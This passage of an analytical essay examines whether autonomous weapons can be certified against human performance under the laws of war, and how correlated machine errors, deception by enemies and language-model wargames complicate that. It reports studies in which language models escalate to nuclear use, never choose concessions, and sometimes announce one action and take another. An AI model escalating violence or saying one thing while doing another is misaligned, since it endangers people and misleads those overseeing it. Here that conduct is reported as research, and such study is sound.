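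A narrower certificate would be much easier to justify for some missions. Trabucco and Heller suggest limiting a weapon to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. An army might certify a weapon to attack submarines in a closed area of sea, where there are no civilian submarines and little else to confuse it. Heller also cites proposals to program weapons so that no commander could order them to attack anything they had identified as civilian. This would prevent some deliberate crimes, but not attacks on civilians whom the weapon had mistaken for combatants.

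The manufacturer should not issue the certificate. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the treaty must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Heller insists that states must not leave this decision to companies. A certificate should also lapse after a software update, or when the enemy starts disguising its vehicles, because the weapon or its targets would then differ from those tested.

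More time does not guarantee a good decision. Heller's own evidence includes the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The military expected an attack from that kind of car, and its personnel followed this one for about eight hours without realising their mistake. Officials who expected a weapon to work, and whose superiors wanted it at the front, could misread a test report in the same way. An army could reduce that risk by paying a separate team to find conditions in which the weapon attacks civilians, and by requiring the certifying officer to answer the team's findings in writing.

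## Judgements that law and morality may reserve for people

Testers can't certify a weapon unless they know the right answers to the test. If they show it 1,000 people, they must know which of them are combatants to count its mistakes. Some of the decisions that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires have no known right answers to test against, and more data on soldiers or machines would not supply them. Some objections to autonomous weapons would also remain even if a weapon got every answer right.

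### Three assessments in one rule

Heller splits the proportionality rule into three assessments: the expected civilian harm, the anticipated military advantage, and whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

Suppose an officer is considering whether to destroy a bridge that an enemy brigade needs. Civilian harm is the easiest of the three to measure. If there is a 40% chance that a bus with ten passengers will be on the bridge, and none of them would survive, the expected number of deaths is four. Testers can't judge the 40% forecast from a single attack, but they can judge such forecasts from a long record, where a bus should turn up in about 40% of the cases that received that forecast. Armies already have standard methods for estimating civilian harm. Engineers could program these methods into a weapon, and testers could then compare its forecasts with those of officers.

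Military advantage is only partly measurable. Engineers can estimate that the brigade will need two days to find another crossing. The value of those two days depends on the commander's plan, and they are worth nothing if the brigade was about to retreat anyway. Nobody can observe afterwards how the battle would have gone with the bridge still standing. Even the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who defends autonomous weapons, thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future.

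The third assessment is not a forecast at all. An officer who knew for certain that the attack would kill four people and delay the brigade by two days would still have to decide whether four deaths were too many. Elliot Winter, an international lawyer, has proposed converting both sides into lives, with civilian deaths on one side and the lives that the attack would save on the other. An attack would then be lawful if

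H ≤ k × A

Here *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is the number of lives saved, and *k* is the number of civilian deaths that an attacker may accept for each life saved. If the delay would save six soldiers and *k* is 1, the limit is six deaths and the officer may attack. If *k* is 0.5, the limit is three and the attack is unlawful. Two officers who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Heller doubts that the conversion is always possible, and gives the example of an attack that would destroy vital civilian infrastructure along with one tank and its four soldiers.

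### Experts do not agree on the number

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experienced people agree on *k* in practice, even if no treaty states it. They found that experts and officers understood the principle but did not agree on how to apply it. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

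In written answers, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. This is poor evidence of how either army fights, because the answers were only on paper and the finding was reported by an Israeli institute where one of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, works. The lack of agreement is harder to dismiss. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped experts would help find the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but he concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

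Engineers could train software to imitate officers' decisions, but the software's *k* would then depend on whose officers they chose. Testers could measure how often the software agreed with people, but not how often it was right.

Heller replies that there is no reason to think soldiers are any better at this, and that many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can truly apply the rule either. This fairly answers anyone who claims that people do it well. But his own standard requires the state to prove that its weapon does at least as well as soldiers, and a state cannot prove that if nobody can score the judgement.

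His argument is stronger for missions in which the third assessment hardly arises. A ship's defences against missiles normally endanger no civilians. If the target is as valuable as Osama bin Laden was, only massive civilian harm would count as excessive, so a machine would not need to weigh harm against value precisely. A very accurate weapon also makes the judgement easier, because it puts fewer bystanders at risk. In all these cases a person can make the value judgement before launch. If a machine had to weigh the bus against the bridge during its flight, somebody would have to give it a value for *k*, and few governments would want to publish the value they used.

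### The reasonable military commander

Courts have no list of correct answers to check such decisions against, so they ask what a certain kind of person would have decided. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. It suggested that the relative values of military advantage and civilian harm must be those a "reasonable military commander" would assign. Three years later, in the Galić case on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges similarly asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

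This commander is a human comparator, like the careful and competent driver of British law. Nobody has measured how such commanders perform. The standard lets a court condemn the worst decisions while allowing commanders to differ over the close ones.

It also protects commanders from hindsight. Lothar Rendulic was a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, which they never did. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because they judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. The charge concerned military necessity rather than proportionality. Reviewers may find it difficult to judge this way, since a decision tends to look worse once they know that it killed many people. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) describe an experiment that tests lay people, legal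 experts and people with field experience for this bias.

The standard does not specify which commander counts as reasonable. The committee on the NATO bombing admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values, and that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases. It expected agreement only where the harm was clearly disproportionate. The standard also does not specify how much danger commanders should accept for their own troops to spare civilians. That matters for an uncrewed weapon, because a commander with no crew at risk has less excuse for attacking early.

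A court can apply the standard to an autonomous weapon by asking whether a reasonable commander would have launched it, there and then, knowing what it could and couldn't do. The court doesn't have to ask whether the weapon reasons like a commander. Heller gives the example of a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot when only a few civilians are nearby. If dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight, the soldier has committed no crime. A cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes, but a loitering munition may search for an hour, and a reasonable commander would expect a street to change more in an hour. The standard could therefore require a shorter search or a smaller area. It would be much less useful if commanders did not understand the weapon well enough to know what to expect.

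Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, draws a similar lesson from the disagreement among experts. He would apply proportionality by examining how an army reached its decision and how it investigated the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the survey, instead proposes interpreting the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. The comparison with a human would matter even more under that approach, because software has no character to assess.

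### The children with toy guns

Distinction is different because there is usually a fact about whether someone is a lawful target. The dispute is over how much a machine must understand about people to discover that fact. In Human Rights Watch's example of the children with toy guns, their mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop playing near the soldier. Human Rights Watch feared that an autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller separates three tasks that the example combines.

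The first judgement is whether the guns are toys. Even children lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but pointing a toy gun at a soldier is not direct participation. If the guns are visibly toys, the children's intentions don't matter. The international lawyer Marco Sassóli observes that the soldier could not lawfully fire even if the mother was inciting the children to hatred and they sincerely wanted to kill him. A machine that reliably recognised toy guns would therefore reach the lawful result without understanding the scene.

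If the toys look exactly like real rifles, the mother's words are the best evidence. Heller argues that a machine would probably understand "put your toys down" as well as a soldier would, and better if she spoke a language the soldier didn't know. That is plausible for a ground robot with a microphone and good translation software, but a munition circling several hundred metres up would not pick up her voice.

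In the hardest version, the guns look realistic and nobody says anything helpful. Heller accepts that a machine might recognise the mother's expression as fear, but thinks a person would better understand that she dreaded a terrible misunderstanding and was probably not trying to protect two young insurgents. He also writes that there is "no question" that a human soldier would be better at recognising the children's actions as play. His reservation, described earlier, is that a terrified and sleepless soldier may not use this ability.

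The concession still matters, because in this situation a rested soldier has a real advantage that better cameras would not remove. But a weapon that could not interpret the scene could still spare the children by holding its fire, since IHL requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It would sometimes fail to shoot a real attacker, but an army can tolerate that more easily when no soldier is there to be harmed.

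Heller thinks such cases are uncommon because the law relies mostly on what people visibly do. A combatant in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight. Soldiers surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. An aircraft's crew waggles the wings and, if possible, opens the cockpit, while a ship's crew ceases fire and lowers the flag. Someone who wants to surrender but shows no sign of it remains a target. In his 2025 reply, Heller calls this the "machine logic" of IHL and argues that soldiers can obey the law only because it does not require them to read minds.

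The philosopher Robert Sparrow answers that signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising one requires recognising an intention. Enemies can also fake them. Heller points out that fake surrenders would have died out long ago if people were good at detecting them. Bo objects more generally that distinction requires "contextual and evaluative judgements" as well as object recognition.

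Heller is right that the law doesn't require mind-reading, but visible acts still need interpretation. The First Additional Protocol protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The word "should" brings back a human standard, because it refers to what a competent observer would have noticed. Suppose a soldier climbs out of a burning vehicle carrying an unconscious comrade, with his rifle still slung on his back. He needs his hands to carry the comrade, so he hasn't raised them. A programmer can add this case to the training data only if someone has already thought of it.

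### Objections that do not depend on the score

The toy-gun argument would no longer apply if a machine understood the scene as well as a person does, but other objections would. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2016 that a machine, being "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than people. He wrote that "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold" each time. However, in a 2013 report he had recognised that states might have a duty to use machines if the machines could comply with IHL better than people.

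Sparrow's objection concerns the relationship between enemies. He holds that the rules of war rest on respect for the humanity of the people one fights, and that autonomous weapons violate it. Soldiers already show a version of this respect, even to people they have been trying to kill, when they accept a surrender or treat a wounded prisoner. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's similarly titled article, summarizes his claim as saying that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, either fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or convey disrespect. The reply disputes that distinction.

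One form of the argument from dignity concerns the killer. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer write that the victim becomes "a data point in an automated killing machinery" that does not understand what taking a life means. The other form concerns the victim's experience. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from drone attacks in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them.

Heller finds the second form easier to answer. The drones over Yemen had human pilots, so the evidence shows at most that people fear remote killing. Someone under a falling bomb also cannot tell whether a person or a program released it. Some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that victims of a human killer suffer the added anguish of knowing that he could take pity on them and will not.

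### Who decides when the machine fires?

Heller's main reply to Heyns is that a machine does not decide anything. It carries out a rule that people gave it, for example to fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95% and otherwise keep searching. The people who chose the rule and launched the weapon decided to kill. Sparrow himself allows that one could regard the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. The relationship that matters would then be between the enemy and the officer who authorised the launch.

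The officer does not know which individuals the weapon will attack. The ICRC regards this as the crucial problem, because the user's intention is not directly linked to each attack. Heller replies that older weapons and tactics raise the same issue. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range after a helicopter launches it. Soldiers also fire into areas where they suspect the enemy is hiding, without choosing individual targets. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet know as little about the people below as the user of an autonomous weapon does.

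These examples show that Heyns's demand is ambiguous. It may mean that a person must make a new decision before each launch, in which case a commander who sends out a searching drone has met it. If it means a new decision before each death, neither the drone nor much of modern artillery meets it.

Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison. They argue that the torpedo has far less autonomy than the AI systems that worry critics, which would identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They add that soldiers who fire blindly into a wood may not know who their target is, but they do know what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for the violence. In their view, setting a program's rules in advance is not the same as making the decision in the moment.

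Autonomous weapons can also differ from artillery in practice, because a mortar crew can stop after the first shell if they hear a child scream, while a weapon that nobody can recall will continue unless its designers anticipated the scream. Long use doesn't make a practice acceptable either. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997. Still, Heller's examples show that critics who rely on dignity need to explain how their argument applies to bombers and artillery as well.

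### What it costs to refuse a better weapon

Heller then asks critics to justify the consequences of a ban. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, rejecting it for the sake of dignity means accepting the extra deaths. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, philosophers who share some of the moral doubts, concede that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh those doubts. Sparrow also accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the weapons. Alex Leveringhaus, however, says that one could oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot. Heller admits that no argument can refute such a position, because people either accept its premises or don't.

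Schwarz and Renic dispute how the choice is framed. They think Heller treats war as an engineering problem, in which people look like defective machines, and they doubt that anyone could easily establish the costs and benefits. They argue that IHL assumes fallible human agents, so a machine is outside the institution that the law regulates even if it performs well. They also expect autonomous weapons to make war more violent. They developed this idea earlier in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), drawing on the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders to argue that killing becomes easier to expand as it becomes more systematic and less emotional.

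Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons must choose between two objections. If they object that the machines will cause more suffering, they are making a prediction and should change their minds if it proves false. If they would reject the machines anyway, they still have to explain why to the people whom the machines would have saved. This is a good challenge, but someone can hold both views and give each some weight. The prediction is also worth considering in its own right, because cheap weapons could increase the number of attacks even if each attack became more accurate.

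Heller and Sparrow are partly discussing different victims. Heller's strongest case concerns civilians, whereas Sparrow's argument about respect concerns enemy combatants, whom IHL allows soldiers to kill. A human soldier may choose to spare a lawful target out of compassion, and a machine will not unless somebody has programmed it to. Heller doubts that this is much of a loss, because soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and fear, and because an army loses if enough of its soldiers refuse to fight, which is a good outcome only if it was the aggressor. One could therefore accept weapons that attack missiles or radars and still object to those that select people. Respect for dignity is a reason to draw that line, and doing so does not put civilians at greater risk in settings where the machines are not the safer option.

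### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that waging war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He considered who that could be when a machine is sophisticated enough to make its own choices. The programmer could not have foreseen what it would do, and may have warned users of that. The commander gave an order but did not control how the machine carried it out. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that if none of them is responsible, using the machine is unethical.

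Sparrow was writing about future machines, and accepted that the autonomous weapons of the time were comparable to other long-range weapons. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that, for such weapons, at least one person will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for its consequences.

Criminal law is more demanding, because a war crime requires a guilty mind. Heller shows that this requirement leaves a smaller gap in criminal responsibility than critics suppose. A person who uses a weapon to kill civilians on purpose is guilty, and the weapon's software will probably keep evidence of the order. When many people share the work, one may know something that another does not. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated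 it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer knew from testing the software. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

Heller accepts that a real gap remains if the weapon does something that nobody foresaw, but he argues that the same gap exists with human soldiers. On his reading, a soldier commits no war crime if he honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank, or shoots a small child because he believes her stuffed animal is a grenade, even if the mistake is grossly negligent. The gap would count against autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the existing one, which depends on how often they make such errors.

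Bo accepts that the human gap exists but rejects it as a fixed standard. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly to governments that lack the will to investigate other harm. If so, the better response to the child's death is to demand more of soldiers and their superiors, and then hold the users of machines to the same standard. Heller's comparison cannot show that the present level of impunity is acceptable.

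The comparison also omits what an army can do short of a trial. After an honest mistake, officers can question the soldier, retrain him or remove him from duty. After a machine's mistake, they can question whoever launched it, but only about the launch.

Separating kinds of responsibility eases much of the disagreement. Sparrow is right that punishing officers for what they could not foresee would be unfair, but punishment is only one part of responsibility, and a state can assign other parts whether or not the machine resembles a person. It can name an officer for each launch who must understand the weapon's limits, explain the result and withdraw the weapon if it goes wrong. The state itself owes compensation for violations by its armed forces, and a victim's family does not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind.

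### A human mind or a responsible human

Two imaginary weapons help show what each argument requires. The first understands people perfectly. It recognises the mother's fear and sees that the children are playing, but the army kept no record of who launched it or why. Human Rights Watch's objection to the toy-gun case no longer applies to this weapon, so that argument depended on comparing the machine with a human mind. The responsibility gap is no smaller. Heyns's objection also still applies, because he objected even to a machine that outperforms people.

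The second weapon is crude and matches shapes, but a named officer chooses the area, the time and the class of target for each launch, decides in advance how much civilian harm the target could justify, and answers for the result. This closes most of the responsibility gap. The officer has made the value judgement that proportionality requires, and it stays valid as long as the facts behind it still hold. This arrangement may also meet Sparrow's demand for respect, if the relationship that matters is between the officer and the enemy. However, the weapon still endangers the children and the soldier carrying his comrade.

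Heyns's argument and the dignity argument about the killer both require a person to consider the particular death. Neither weapon ensures this, even if someone signs a launch order. Heller's examples of older weapons weaken these two arguments most, because few bomber crews would meet the requirement.

For a torpedo in a closed stretch of sea, the responsible officer seems to be enough. In a street where children are playing, the army would also need a way to tell play from an attack. For now, that means either a person who can see the street or a weapon that holds fire whenever the identification is uncertain.

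## Machine errors that a human comparison misses

Suppose tests reliably showed that an autonomous weapon misidentifies 1% of the vehicles it examines, the same rate as the soldiers it would replace. The weapon would pass the performance test but could still be much more dangerous than the soldiers, because an average error rate does not show whether errors happen one at a time or all together.

### Equal averages, unequal risk

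If an army's weapons make *n* decisions and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*. The spread around that number depends on *r*, the correlation between errors in any two decisions. When *r* is 0, one error gives no information about whether another will occur. When *r* is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together. The variance of the total number of errors is

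np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and the (*n* − 1)*r* in the brackets adds the effect of each decision's correlation with all the others. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the results are:

| Correlation (*r*) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
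| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. A standard deviation of 70 around an average of 10 means that most days are uneventful and a few are disastrous, since a weapon can't make fewer than zero errors. For example, a weapon might make no mistakes on 98 days out of 100 but misidentify half of all vehicles on the other two, when fresh snow has changed their outlines. At 1,000 decisions a day, it would make about 500 errors on each snowy day. It would still average 10 errors a day, and the correlation would be about 0.49.

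This makes a weapon much harder to certify. The earlier estimate of about 2,200 encounters to show a modest advantage over soldiers assumed that errors were independent. If *r* were 0.5 and testers ran all 2,200 on one day, they would learn about as much as from two independent encounters. They would probably also pick a day without snow and record no errors. To have a 95% chance of including a snowy day, they would have to test on about 150 randomly chosen days.

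A thousand errors do the same direct harm whether they are spread over 100 days or fall on two, but a sudden burst can overwhelm a town's hospitals, and an enemy may mistake it for a deliberate massacre. However, correlated errors are easier to notice, and engineers may be able to correct every copy of the software with one update, whereas no army can retrain all its soldiers overnight. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many decisions the weapons make before somebody notices the problem.

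### Why copies fail together

Copies of a weapon run the same software, which engineers trained on one set of pictures. If those pictures included no lorries covered in fresh snow, every copy may make the same mistake on the same morning.

Buying weapons from several manufacturers helps an army only if the products fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make different errors. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

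Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer would attract people too, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to err together. The study also used exam questions rather than targets. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that models from two suppliers make independent judgements.

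Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms making independent random choices, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. A rejected applicant could not count on a different result at the next firm. Similarly, a civilian misidentified by one autonomous weapon might also be misidentified by the next.

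Soldiers' errors can be correlated too, through common orders, training or rumour, but people who receive the same briefing may still judge it differently. Before the My Lai massacre in 1968, American officers told their men that civilians would have left the village and that anyone still there would be the enemy or a sympathiser. The soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, though some refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of civilians to protect them.

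A fair comparison would therefore measure *r* for soldiers as well as for machines. The shooting experiments described earlier measured individuals, so they can't show how strongly errors are correlated within a platoon.

### Unfamiliar conditions

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the affected junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its software could treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Most human drivers, who had no more warning than the cars, managed by taking turns.

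No one could have predicted this from the crash statistics for Waymo's cars, because an average over millions of ordinary miles includes very few citywide power cuts. The cars failed fairly safely, by stopping. A weapon could hold fire, but only if its software detects that something is unusual. Recognition programs sometimes give a high score to an object unlike anything in their training pictures, and a weapon relying on that score would attack instead of holding fire.

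Heller answers doubts about testing by saying that no training prepares soldiers for everything either, which is true here as well. But different conditions cause problems for people and for machines. Snow on a lorry would hardly trouble a soldier who grew up with winters, while darkness that blinds the soldier may not affect a heat sensor. Testers who include only the conditions that people find difficult will therefore miss some that defeat the machine.

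### An enemy who studies the system

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot sentry. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of the robot while engineers trained its software to detect people. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed the two under the box, who were giggling.

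The robot's accuracy during the first six days did not predict its accuracy on the seventh, because the Marines had started trying to defeat it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to make the same point, that force in war is directed at "an animate object that reacts". A weapon's error rate therefore depends partly on what the enemy has learned about it. A test that uses only targets chosen by the weapon's own side measures something closer to its error rate at the start of a war, before the enemy has adapted.

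People are easy to deceive too. Armies have long used dummy tanks, and false reports can send whole units to the wrong place. But an enemy who captures one copy of a weapon can try tricks on it thousands of times in private, which nobody can do with a captured sentry. Any trick that works will probably also work on the other copies until engineers change the software. The code that Ukrainian investigators say they read on the Zaporizhzhia drone would help an enemy build decoys.

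Deception can also endanger civilians. If an enemy learns that a weapon ignores ambulances, it may paint its lorries to look like them, and the weapon's owner may respond by removing ambulances from the protected list. An enemy that wants to provoke an atrocity could place a fake missile launcher beside a school. Soldiers can be fooled in both ways too, but they can walk closer or ask a neighbour what the object is.

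### Machines that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of that loss within about half an hour. A large automated sell order had set off rapid trading by other programs, which bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. An exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. The individual programs mostly worked as designed, so comparing any one of them with a human trader could have missed the danger.

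Johnson explains this kind of failure with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. In a tightly coupled system, each part reacts quickly to the others, which leaves little time to recover after something goes wrong. If the system is also complex, nobody can foresee all the ways its parts may interact. Johnson's argument is theoretical, but it could plausibly apply to a border where both sides have automatic weapons. If one side's drone strayed, the other side's defences could shoot it down, and the first side's software could treat the shot as an attack and return fire before an officer had finished reading the first alert.

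Human armies also escalate by accident, but usually over hours or days, which gives leaders time to call each other. A stock exchange can halt all trading and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, but no comparable authority can halt a fight between two hostile armies or undo a missile strike.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Officials already use language models to analyse crises, so researchers have tested the models in wargames, exercises in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. When experts play the same game, researchers can compare them directly with the models.

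Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each advising the US president during an imaginary confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first of two rounds, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave the same game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and had each model write a whole team's discussion before choosing its actions.

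The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This doesn't show that the models agreed with the experts on those actions, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. The count also treats every action as equally important, but a difference on firing at the Chinese vessels could matter more than agreement on the other 20 actions. GPT-3.5 had the highest count, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire at the vessels.

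The simulated discussions differed from human ones more than the totals did. Simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to make them argue. Describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results. Human advisers can catch one another's mistakes by disagreeing, so a model that simulates six advisers who agree provides much less of a check than six people do.

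Newer models still often choose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with students on US university courses in four simulated crises, three of which had two rounds. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round.

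The students were not crisis experts, and each decision had only one human answer, the one their group chose. The study therefore can't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. Without that figure, the 33% agreement may mean that the model is strange or just that the question was difficult.

### Nuclear crises played by models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment without human players, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. In some games, there was a small chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the one the model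 had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the 95% figure to nuclear threats instead, but in Payne's results at least one side sent nuclear signals in every game. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to full nuclear war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

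An average again hid the most important result. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games overall, but in only 17% of those without a deadline and all of those with one. A tester who ran only games without a deadline might have concluded that it was the safest of the three models. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to the deadline.

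In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for so long that Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead launched a nuclear campaign, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier moves, but it was wrong because the approaching deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

When models played copies of themselves, the crises also differed greatly from model to model. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, in the only one of the 21 games without tactical nuclear use. One game per pair is too few to establish which model is safer, but these results show why testing a single system may not reveal how two will interact.

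These results are poor evidence that machines are more warlike than people. Nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under Payne's rules, which generally gave territory to the side that escalated further. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but as Payne acknowledges, the record is short and may partly reflect luck. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that we can learn about language models from such games, but very little about how humans make decisions in a crisis.

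Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but contain much less about accepting defeat, and to deter enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but unproven. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers and report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they do not know the answer.

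In a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions, though some of the disagreement may be because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time. Copies of a language model therefore don't always make the same choice, but they may still share a tendency.

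Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the eight models to choose no escalation, at 58%, and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%, so an average aggression score could make it look moderate. A model's choices can also depend on the language it reasons in. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

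No wargame can show what a person or a model would do in a real war. Human players know that nobody will die, and a model's behaviour may change with its next version. The experts' choices also can't be treated as correct answers, because Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis to have no best action. A model that chooses differently from the experts may be wrong, or it may have avoided a mistake that they share. Researchers need a standard other than the experts' behaviour to call its choice an error.

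### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, which provides one such standard. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.

None of these questions depends on how well a soldier would do. The V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London in the Second World War could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Comparing them with bomber crews of the period, who sometimes missed their targets by miles, could at most have shown that both methods were very inaccurate. It would not have made the rocket lawful under today's rules.

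Reviewers can also look for failures that an average hides by asking what happens when a weapon loses its communications link, snow covers its targets, or an enemy imitates a protected vehicle. But Article 36 doesn't prescribe how to test a weapon or how reliable it must be. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely learn which conditions the reviewers considered. Reviewers also have to imagine in advance how and where a weapon will be used, and they may overlook the same unusual conditions that the engineers did.

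### Testing by type of failure

Testers can look for particular failures instead of measuring overall accuracy. For the problems described above, a programme of tests might look like this:

| Type of failure | Test | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | Show the same scenes to many copies and to rival products | How often they attack the same wrong target |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Add snow, smoke, damaged vehicles and faulty sensors | Whether the weapon holds fire |
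| Deception | Give a separate team a copy and several weeks to fool it | Which tricks work, and whether they put civilians at risk |
| Machine-speed interaction | Run it against other automatic systems | Whether the exchange grows, and how long people have to stop it |

Aviation regulators already take a similar approach. They require that a failure capable of destroying a large passenger aircraft be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure be able to cause it. Designers can't satisfy these requirements by showing that human pilots cause more crashes.

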